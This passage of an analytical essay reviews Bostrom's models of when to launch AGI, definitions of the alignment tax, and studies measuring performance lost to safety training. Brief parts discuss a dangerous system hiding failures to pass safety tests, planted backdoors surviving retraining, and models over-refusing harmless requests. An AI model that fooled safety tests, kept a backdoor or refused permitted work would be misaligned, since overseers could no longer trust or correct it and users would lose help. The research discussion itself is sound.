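The models so far assume steady progress in safety, but Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI is ready. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 5 percent a year before that point. Afterward it falls at 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for one year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. The risk therefore falls by 30 percent in the first 3.6 months after AGI is ready and by 48 percent in the first 1.3 years. The following five years remove only 23 percent of what is left.

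The table shows the best pause after AGI is ready, using the same discounting, quality of life and risk aversion as the last row of the previous table. The columns give the risk today, before any of this progress.

| Time until AGI is ready | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
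| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at those points. The recommended length therefore depends largely on the timetable he chose. A short pause can also leave a lot of risk. If AGI is ready now and the risk is 50 percent, the best plan in the model is to launch after 1.3 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 26 percent.

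Bostrom then considers the case where people can also speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose it is five years away and the risk today is 20 percent. If nobody speeds it up, the best launch date is 5.8 years from now, at a risk of 9.4 percent. If people can have AGI immediately, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5 percent. They launch four and a half years earlier with only about one percentage point more risk, because most of the safety progress comes after AGI is ready, whenever that is. Bostrom therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and then taking more time before deploying it.

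The advice depends on the late burst of progress. Researchers will plausibly make faster progress with the real system, since they can build oversight into the model itself and look for failures as they gradually increase its abilities. But Bostrom also assumes that the burst will be just as large if people skip the five years of research before it. The experiment with automated alignment researchers gives some reason to doubt this, since the AI agents relied on benchmarks and methods that people had already developed.

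Someone who expects steady safety progress, without the burst, should mostly favour either almost no pause or a long one, depending on the initial risk and how fast it falls. In Bostrom's risk-averse model, the best pause is four days if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, and 8.4 years if it starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

In the main scenarios, he also assumes that a finished but unreleased system adds no danger of its own. But thieves might steal it, or it might escape. If these risks added 5 percentage points to the yearly hazard in Binder's model, the best wait at a g of 20 percent would fall from five years to less than six months. Bostrom tests a similar possibility by doubling the death rate once AGI is ready. If the doubling starts today and the risk is 20 percent, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

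### What a safety test is worth

In practice nobody will know the exact risk of a finished system. Bostrom supposes it could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely, which makes the average 50 percent. Each time safety work reduces the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. The system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk has an 80 percent chance of passing.

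The average risk is down to 40 percent by the first test, about two months after AGI is ready. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, because safer systems are more likely to pass, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The developer can then launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, instead of fixing a date. If AGI is ready today, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years for a system that starts with a 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that starts at 99 percent.

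Testing can make the average launch later or earlier. In the scenario where AGI is ready now, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the slower progress after the burst is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility rises by 3.6 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. The gains in Bostrom's other scenarios are smaller, partly, he says, because he assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

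A test helps a developer only if the result could change the decision to launch. The test must also be hard to fool. If a dangerous system could hide half of its failures, a pass on the first test would lower the estimated risk only from 40 to 34 percent. Bostrom's model leaves out this possibility, which is most worrying for the systems that developers most need to catch.

### Counting only the living

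Critics of the paper object most strongly to its person-affecting view. In the online discussion, one commenter argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and preventing climate change, for example, than on amenities for the present population. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

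Many living people care about their children's happiness and humanity's survival as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom responded that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He left concern for humanity's survival to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not yet written.

That omission matters because the best launch date for people alive today is only slightly better for them than much later dates. In the model without discounting, if the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best date is eight months away and gives an average of 1,121 more years of life. Waiting five years gives 1,094, about 2 percent less, but lowers the risk from 18.6 to 11.8 percent. A fairly weak concern for future generations is therefore enough to justify waiting years instead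 of months. Another commenter calculated that people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations should wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 percent.

Average life expectancy also doesn't reflect who gets the extra years. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people but give the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 to 42 years. When a commenter raised this kind of case, Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to allowing technological progress, and that such a lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on moral considerations that the calculation leaves out.

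### Longer lives without superintelligence

Fewer people would die waiting for a safer launch if ordinary medicine improved. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years, cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. People could then wait 50 years with about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. He also models a sudden fall in the death rate, to 1 in 1,400, when AGI becomes ready. If AGI is ready now and the risk is 50 percent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5 percent instead of 3.

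One commenter objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely advances in longevity medicine are. Bostrom agreed that such advances would justify waiting longer, but noted that progress has been slow and that new treatments might be too expensive for most people. He thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which would be another reason to pause late. He also saw a fair chance that cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, already works well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it.

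He offered no probabilities in reply, which matters because medicine could change the answer without ending ageing. In his model without discounting, with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait would rise from eight months to 6.6 years if people could expect 80 more years of life without superintelligence instead of 40.

### Pauses that backfire

In all of these models, one person can set the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has such control, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which might cover the first burst of safety progress but not a pause of 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would probably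 need an agreement with rivals or government action.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Regulators may add paperwork without reducing the danger, or build a system of control that outlasts its purpose. A temporary pause may also become permanent if the people in charge prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives.

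A commenter replied that many items on this list describe a pause that fails, and that a real pause would last until there was broad agreement to end it. That is a fair criticism of the list as an argument against a pause that works. But someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the chance of getting a bad one, and Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures. He also mentions possible benefits of an unsuccessful campaign, such as more money for safety research.

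An overhang could make even a well-enforced pause dangerous. If developers stop training more capable models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they can make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Suppose the computing power used for the largest models normally triples each year. If the supply of chips keeps growing at that rate through a two-year pause, developers can then train a model with nine times as much computing power as the last one. They reach the scale they would have reached without the pause, but nobody has experience with the systems in between.

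The size of the overhang depends on what else stops during the pause. If investors lose interest and the supply grows by only 50 percent a year, the leap is 2.25-fold, and development remains about 15 months behind where it would have been without a pause. The commenter argued that a successful pause would also restrict progress in chips and algorithms. Limits on chips seem easier to enforce than limits on ideas, since large data centres are hard to hide. Bostrom offers the overhang as a possibility and doesn't estimate its size, so it is more a reason to design a pause carefully than to reject one.

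The concern about an overhang also counts against parts of his own plan. Chips and algorithms would accumulate during a pause after AGI is ready too. Rushing to AGI would leave people too little time to learn from weaker systems, which is part of the concern about an overhang.

Bostrom favors pausing late mainly because safety research progresses fastest just after AGI is ready. Under his assumptions, with a starting risk of 20 percent and AGI five years away, an extra year of research beforehand lowers the risk at the time AGI is ready from 15.5 to 14.7 percent. The first 3.6 months afterwards lower it from 15.5 to 10.8 percent. Progress returns to its pre-AGI rate of 5 percent a year 1.3 years after AGI is ready. Any further year of waiting lowers the final risk by the same amount whether it comes before or after AGI is ready.

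Anyone who thinks that safety needs several extra years therefore has reasons to take some of them early. During an early pause, there is no finished AGI to steal, research that has to happen in sequence gets the calendar time it needs, and governments can negotiate before so valuable a system is ready to use. But researchers would be working on systems that may differ from the eventual AGI, and the pause may use up political support needed later. If having a finished AGI really does bring a burst of safety progress, the first year or so of waiting should still come after AGI is ready, provided developers can keep the system secure and persuade their rivals to wait.

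## What counts as an alignment tax and how it is measured

Bostrom's models of delay count only the time that safety takes. The alignment tax also includes any extra staff and computing power that safety requires, and any performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead people into thinking only of money. At one extreme they describe, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, aligning a system makes it useless, so people must choose between an unaligned system and none at all.

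### From extra time to a tax

An early version of the idea concerned only time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would therefore need at least four and a half years if the careless one took three, and at least twelve if it took ten.

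Yudkowsky argued partly from other kinds of engineering. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding, and that NASA has produced almost bug-free software at 100 times the usual cost per line. He also listed work that only the careful project would do, such as building tools to monitor the AI and waiting for people to approve its major actions. These examples make extra time a sensible default assumption, but they don't establish the 50 percent figure. The NASA example is also about money, which a rich developer might be able to spend without taking longer.

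In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, judges alignment methods by how much developers must sacrifice to use them, because anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead. He calls a method "competitive" if it produces systems about as capable and efficient as the best that anyone could build by any means. More precisely, the share of resources that goes to alignment research and extra running costs should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. He sets this demanding standard partly because it is easier to tell whether a method adds almost no overhead than to estimate how much overhead a less efficient method will add in future systems.

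The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* credits a 2020 talk by Christiano with distinguishing between lowering the tax and getting developers to pay it. Suppose a developer will accept running costs up to 5 percent higher, and the only known way to align its model adds 8 percent. Researchers could bring the extra cost down to 5 percent, either by improving the method or by switching to a kind of AI that is easier to align. Alternatively, regulators or an agreement with rivals could lead the developer to accept 8 percent. A funder can support either kind of work, and lowering the tax makes it easier to get developers to pay it, because people agree more readily to a small cost than to a large one.

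Machine-learning researchers often use "alignment tax" to mean only lost performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the trade-off to neural networks that became less accurate at classification when researchers trained them to resist attacks. It defines the safety tax as the general performance that training on safety data will "inevitably sacrifice". This definition assumes a loss that experiments need to test for, since safety training might also leave performance unchanged or improve it.

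### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, writing about his work at OpenAI in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the tax into three parts. The performance tax is any loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. The development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release.

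Leike guessed that making InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and OpenAI later cut the time to about three months by reusing data and code. He didn't expect such savings to continue indefinitely, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to judge.

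Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made a similar division. A performance tax makes a system less "performance-competitive", a development tax makes it less "cost-competitive", and a time-to-deployment tax makes it less "date-competitive". Cost-competitiveness does not match the development tax exactly, because it covers the cost of running a system as well as building it. In Kokotajlo's terms, a developer who uses extra computing power to make up for lost ability turns a performance problem into a cost problem.

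Which tax matters most depends on the circumstances. Kokotajlo imagines that the first AI to reach a certain level improves so fast that its owners gain control of the future. In that case, a rival AI that was twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days later. If AI instead transformed the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay would hardly matter, but a lasting difference in price or ability would.

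Leike's definition also leaves out time lost before a pretrained model exists. Yudkowsky's concern included this earlier time, which his careful project loses by, for example, rejecting designs that its staff can't inspect.

### Lost performance as extra computing

It is hard to tell from a five-point drop on a test how much the loss costs a developer. Leike suggests measuring the tax as the percentage of extra computing power the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned one.

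One way to use extra computing power is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a person or program picks the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match one from the unaligned model, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100 percent. Leike also gives the example of a model that needs four answers on 10 percent of tasks. He calculates the tax as 4 × 10 percent, or 40 percent, but the model would have produced one of the four answers anyway, so by his own definition the tax is 3 × 10 percent, or 30 percent. If all tasks cost the same, a developer that would have spent $1 million on one answer per task would spend $1.3 million.

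The same tax can correspond to very different drops in test scores. Suppose that each attempt at a task is independent and that a checker always recognises a correct answer. Making two attempts instead of one then raises a model's success rate from 10 to 19 percent, from 40 to 64 percent, or from 80 to 96 percent, depending on where it starts. A fall from 19 to 10 percent, from 64 to 40 or from 96 to 80 is therefore a 100 percent tax, because the model needs twice as many attempts to recover its earlier score.

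The conversion works only if extra attempts help and a checker can identify the best answer. If the aligned model refuses a request every time, more sampling won't restore the lost performance. If the checker makes mistakes, the tax is higher than these figures.

### Why a very large tax might be bearable

Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in an ordinary market. He is much less worried about a tax on AI systems that do alignment research, because they only have to finish the research at an affordable cost and don't have to win customers from rival systems.

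Suppose each new AI system requires a fixed amount of alignment work, and an untaxed AI researcher could do it for 1 percent of the cost of developing the system. A tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to 11 percent, which a developer might well accept. A tax of 10,000 percent would raise it to 101 percent, roughly doubling the developer's costs. A developer could bear that only if the untaxed research were much cheaper. Leike adds that the tax must not rise much with each new generation of systems, or the taxes will compound.

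Leike also considers a single research programme that finds a way to align systems of any size. He thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable in this case, because the programme is affordable if its total cost after tax is less than the money people can raise in time. With an untaxed cost of $10 million, a tax of 100 times would raise the total to about $1 billion, close to what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026.

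Extra time is harder to get, because if alignment research falls behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike considers very difficult to coordinate. He therefore wants researchers to start early and keep the development and time-to-deployment taxes low. Developers who make up for the performance tax by sampling more answers still need someone to choose the best one. Carlsmith argues that people find conceptual alignment research especially hard to judge, so a developer might generate 100 attempts at a problem and still be unable to tell which one is right.

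### What the measured tax depends on

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

tax = score of pretrained model − score of safety-trained model

where both models take the same general tests. A positive result means that safety training reduced performance, and a negative one means that performance improved.

Comparing an aligned model with a pretrained one can make the alignment tax look low, because the pretrained model hasn't been trained to help the user. Leike reports that people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion. That comparison gives a strongly negative tax, but it mostly measures how much easier the model became to use. To isolate the cost of preventing harm, researchers can compare the model with a "helpful-only" version, which has been trained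 to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. A comparison with the developer's previous release shows customers whether the new product is better, but it combines the cost of safety with the effects of every other change since then.

The choice of baseline can even determine whether the tax is positive or negative. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model after ordinary instruction training, again after further training in step-by-step reasoning, and finally after safety training on the SafeChain dataset. The table shows the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to dangerous questions.

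| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction training | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| Safety training | 56.31 | 30.8% |

The safety-trained model has a tax of 7.09 points compared with the reasoning model, and minus 15.55 points compared with the earlier instruction-trained model. The reasoning model is the right baseline for measuring the effect of safety training because it is the same model immediately before that training. The other comparison also includes the gains from reasoning training, and the instruction-trained model gave harmful answers about half as often as the safety-trained model.

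Two methods' alignment taxes should be compared at the same level of safety. When Huang and colleagues used a dataset of short refusals instead of SafeChain, the tax was higher because the average score fell much further, but the model was also far safer, giving harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of the questions. The safety target should also limit refusals, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. A low safety score can reflect a lack of ability rather than alignment, so *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) excluded safety tests on which the original model scored below 5 percent.

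Ordinary mathematics problems can reveal side effects of safety training, such as forgotten knowledge, but they miss over-refusal because they rarely give a model a reason to refuse. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) instead uses questions that sound sensitive but are safe to answer. Researchers need both kinds of task because a model could pass every mathematics test and still refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is dangerous.

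Small tests can also make the tax look more precise than it is. One of Huang and colleagues' three tests, AIME24, has only 30 questions. The model got 12 right before the SafeChain training and 9 afterwards, and that difference of three questions accounts for nearly half of the drop in its average score. Researchers often don't report such uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

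A measured tax depends on how hard researchers tried to reduce it. Huang and colleagues trained their model five times over on 1,000 safety examples, and more tuning might have preserved more of its reasoning ability. OpenAI removed most of InstructGPT's losses on standard tests by mixing pretraining data into the later training. Such tuning turns part of the performance tax into a development tax, because the developer pays for experiments instead of accepting a weaker model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) therefore counts both the loss of ability and the difficulty of adding a method to existing training as part of the tax.

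### Whether the burden grows with the model

A tax that is affordable for today's models could become unaffordable for larger ones. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring this with the law

B = a × N^α

Here N is the size or capability of a model, and B is the burden, the resources a given method needs to reduce a given fault to a fixed level. The constant a sets the scale, and the exponent α determines how fast the burden grows with N. If N increases tenfold, the burden grows about 3-fold when α is 0.5, 10-fold when it is 1 and about 32-fold when it is 1.5.

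If the developer's budget grows in proportion to the model's size, alignment takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. This is close to Christiano's test of whether extra costs fall towards zero as a share of the total. The threshold depends on how fast the budget grows. For example, if a developer increases its training data in proportion to the model's size, the computing power it needs grows with the square of that size, and alignment takes a shrinking share of that computing budget as long as α is below 2.

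Canale found no earlier paper that measured this burden directly. In October 2026, Canale published two preregistered studies, fixing the methods and decision rules before seeing the outcomes. Both limit how much ability the model may lose and measure the computing power used to correct a fault, which is part of the development tax. The first reanalyses public data on Pythia models trained to classify text. The second trains Qwen2.5 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the exponents, with intervals adjusted for the number of faults tested.

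| Fault corrected | Exponent (interval) | Canale's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam classifiers fooled by attacks (Pythia) | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| False answers | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
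| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger unknown | Could not be estimated | Undetermined |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. With an exponent of 0.48, correcting the stated preferences of the largest Qwen2.5 model would take only about 11 times as much computing power as correcting those of the smallest, although the largest is 144 times the size. Two extra training runs on the largest model lowered the sycophancy exponent to 0.83, which was still too uncertain to draw a conclusion.

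Two checks weaken the favourable results. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they had less to correct. When Canale set each model the target of halving its own error rate instead of reaching a fixed one, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. Excluding the smallest models also tends to raise the exponents. For false answers, fitting only models with at least 7 billion parameters gives an exponent of 0.63, with an interval that extends above 1. Canale repeated the tests for false answers and stated preferences on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and reached the same verdicts. However, the verdict for stated preferences depended on the smallest model.

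Results from small models can also mislead because the amount needed to correct one fault may grow much faster than for the others. Suppose one fault takes 99 units to correct in a small model and this amount grows with model size to the power of 0.5, while another takes 1 unit and grows to the power of 1.2. In a model 1,000 times larger, the first takes about 3,100 units and the second about 4,000. A researcher who looked only at small models would hardly notice the second fault, even though it eventually takes the most to correct.

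Canale is the paper's only author, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Canale tested small, openly available language models on two-choice questions and makes no claim about the most advanced systems. The paper also leaves out the effort of finding faults, which may be much of the burden. When the trainer knew the backdoor's trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor from models of every size tested, but without that knowledge it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five sizes.

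## What safety training costs in performance

Early experiments suggested that alignment methods might stop reducing performance as models grew. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues, tested a simple method, a written prompt that leads a model to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt could reduce the performance of small models, but it had little effect on large ones and sometimes improved them. In 2022 Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also made small models perform worse, while large ones performed better.

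Other results were less encouraging. OpenAI had to mix pretraining data into InstructGPT's RLHF training to recover most of the lost performance. A later, broader study by Lin and colleagues, summarised in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The remedy that worked best was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, but it still left a small loss.

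Safety training could reduce performance more in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers add much of these models' skill late in training, and safety training may follow right afterwards.

### Large losses in reasoning models

Huang and colleagues found that training the model s1.1-32B on the SafeChain dataset lowered its scores on reasoning tests by about 7 points. Their own dataset, DirectRefusal, lowered them by 31 points, including a drop from 91.6 to 48.8 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each DirectRefusal example pairs a dangerous question with the same short piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. Training on it took only ten minutes on eight processors.

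They repeated the test on two other models with 32 billion parameters. The table shows scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with the share of harmful answers in brackets.

| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 (60.4%) | 35.4 (0.8%) | 51.5 (30.8%) |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6 (50.7%) | 40.4 (6.3%) | 54.5 (42.1%) |
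| LIMO32B | 49.5 (29.5%) | 34.8 (1.2%) | 41.4 (30.5%) |

All three reasoning models started from the same instruction-trained model, which scored 40.4 on GPQA. DirectRefusal therefore erased all the gains from reasoning training on that test. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only one point, or two questions out of 198, but it also did little to make the model safer. LIMO32B lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

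Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable if safety training follows reasoning training. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they tested only safety training that contained no ordinary problems. Every DirectRefusal example taught the model to think briefly and then refuse. After that training, a model could well stop working through long mathematics problems, even if it was still able to.

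The measured loss also depends on how researchers run the tests. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal again, apparently with the same settings. The model scored 35.4 on GPQA, the same as in the earlier study, but its MATH-500 score fell by 18 points to 74.4, compared with a 43-point fall in the earlier study. The matching GPQA scores suggest that the two trained models were much alike and that the tests or the marking differed.

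### Forgetting, conflict and unfamiliar text

The simplest explanation for these losses is forgetting. Training adjusts the weights to fit the current examples, and nothing protects skills that those examples don't use. If this is right, mixing in material like that used in earlier training should preserve ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested this by training Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples, with and without 10,000 general ones. Adding the general examples cut the average loss of ability from 6.3 to 1.3 points for Llama and from 5.1 to 2.9 for Qwen. But it also lowered average safety scores by 11 points for Llama and 15 for Qwen. Part of the recovery may therefore reflect weaker safety training, which changes the model less and so causes less forgetting.

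Another explanation concerns the direction of each training step. A gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to improve results fastest on a given set of examples. Safety examples have one gradient and mathematics problems have another. If the two point partly in opposite directions, a step that makes the model safer also makes it worse at mathematics. For a small step, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the loss of reasoning ability as approximately

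loss = −η × ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

Here η is the step size, g_s and g_r are the safety and reasoning gradients, and the brackets denote their inner product, which is negative when the gradients conflict.

Suppose a model had only two weights. Safety improves fastest when a training step changes them in the proportions (3, −2), and performance in mathematics improves fastest along (0, 1). The −2 therefore makes the model worse at mathematics. Replacing it with zero gives the step (3, 0), which avoids that harm and keeps 9/13, or about 69 percent, of the gain in safety.

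If such conflicts cause the tax, protecting the gradient for one ability should preserve that ability more than others. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B, trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Without protection, the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3 to 1.6 percent. It fell only to 3.2 percent when a gradient calculated from truthfulness data was protected, and to 1.9 percent when the gradient came from helpfulness data. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, protecting the helpfulness gradient raised the score by 1.2 points, while protecting the truthfulness gradient left it unchanged.

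The differences are small, and neither gradient preserved the ability to follow instructions. But a general weakening of the safety training would not explain why each gradient protected a different ability. The paper treats conflict between gradients as only one cause, along with poor data, badly judged refusals and the choice of benchmarks.

Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to unfamiliar text. Safety datasets usually contain another model's reasoning, so training on them shifts a model away from how it normally reasons. SafeChain's text came from a model related to DeepSeek32B, which may be why DeepSeek32B lost so little performance in Huang and colleagues' tests.

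Xie and colleagues first varied the amount of unfamiliar text. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the accuracy of s1.1-7B fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent, and its answers to mathematics problems became less like the original model's. This is weak evidence that the change in the answers caused the loss of accuracy, because a stock refusal to a mathematics problem is both unlike the original model's answer and wrong.

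A better test kept the number of examples at 600 and had the model rewrite a growing share of them in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29 percent with no rewriting to 66.4 percent when it had rewritten all of them. This is strong evidence that rewriting helps, but not necessarily because the model finds its own wording more familiar. DirectRefusal repeats one fixed train of thought, and rewriting turns it into hundreds of different ones, so the benefit might come from variety instead. Both experiments also appear to include a model trained on 600 unrewritten examples, which scored 16.4 percent in one and 29 percent in the other. If so, chance alone can move these results by more than ten points.

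They also found that much less data can be enough to produce refusals. Training on ten examples raised the average safety score of s1.1-7B from 38 percent to between 88 and 98 percent, depending on the dataset. Apparently the model could already distinguish dangerous requests and only had to be trained to refuse them. Some of the performance loss in these papers may therefore come from training far longer than necessary, although the model also refused many harmless questions after training on just ten examples.

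### Rewriting the safety data

In DGR, the method Xie and colleagues recommend, the model restates each piece of safety reasoning and each answer in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the task instead of doing it, the researchers use the original text. They then train the model on the resulting text in the usual way. The table compares the loss in average reasoning score with and without rewriting.

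| Model and dataset | Tax without rewriting | Tax with rewriting | Safety score without | Safety score with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 39.3 | 9.1 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 21.4 | 8.3 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

Rewriting reduces the performance lost to safety training by between a fifth and three quarters, with little loss of safety. The remaining loss is 8 to 15 points, which is more than most developers would accept. The safety scores also overstate how safe the models are. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 98.4 on three safety benchmarks but gave harmful answers to about 40 percent of the questions in a fourth, BeaverTails.

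In a further test, Xie and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Training s1.1-7B this way on the rewritten data brought its safety score to 98.7 without reducing its reasoning score, which rose slightly from 57.8 to 59.2. However, the same training on the original data left the safety scores unchanged, which suggests that the comparison model learned almost nothing. Other researchers need to repeat this result before anyone relies on it, particularly because LoRA did so badly in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*.

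### Removing the conflict between gradients

That paper proposes a remedy called orthogonal gradient projection. Every few steps, the method calculates gradients from a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. It then removes the part of each safety step that moves along those gradients, much as in the example with two weights.

The paper reports scores on four safety tests and six tests of general ability. The next table shows the average for each group, for models trained first on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The tax is the drop in the general-ability average. Before this training, the safety averages were 62.7 for Llama3.1-8B and 55.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

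| Method | Llama: tax | Llama: safety | Qwen: tax | Qwen: safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.3 | 79.7 | 5.1 | 88.4 |
| Averaging weights | 1.1 | 72.7 | 2.4 | 77.6 |
| Mixing in general data | 1.3 | 69.2 | 2.9 | 73.7 |
| LoRA | 16.6 | 80.1 | 14.1 | 89.2 |
| Gradient projection | 1.4 | 80.0 | 1.9 | 87.8 |

Averaging weights and mixing in general data both reduce the performance loss, but they also lose much of the safety gained in training. Projection reduces the performance loss to one or two points while keeping almost the same average level of safety. That result is much better evidence for the method than the paper's headline figure, a rise in "average gain" from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for Qwen. The headline figure averages percentage changes, so a test on which the model scores close to zero can dominate it. Nearly all of the improvement for Qwen comes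 from SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.5 to 3.0 percent. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement.

Equal safety averages can also hide differences between tests. With projection, Llama scored 45.8 instead of 59.4 on the WildChat safety test, but a higher score on a test of stereotypes made up for this in the average. A developer who cared mainly about the requests in WildChat might not accept that tradeoff.

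Projection removes some of the performance tax but adds a development tax, because training takes longer. In the paper's comparison, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection took 2 hours 56 minutes and mixing in general data took just over 4 hours. Projection's 60 percent increase in training time adds little to a model's total cost if safety training is a small part of that cost. The method also needs only a few hundred general examples instead of 10,000.

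### Rewarding safe reasoning

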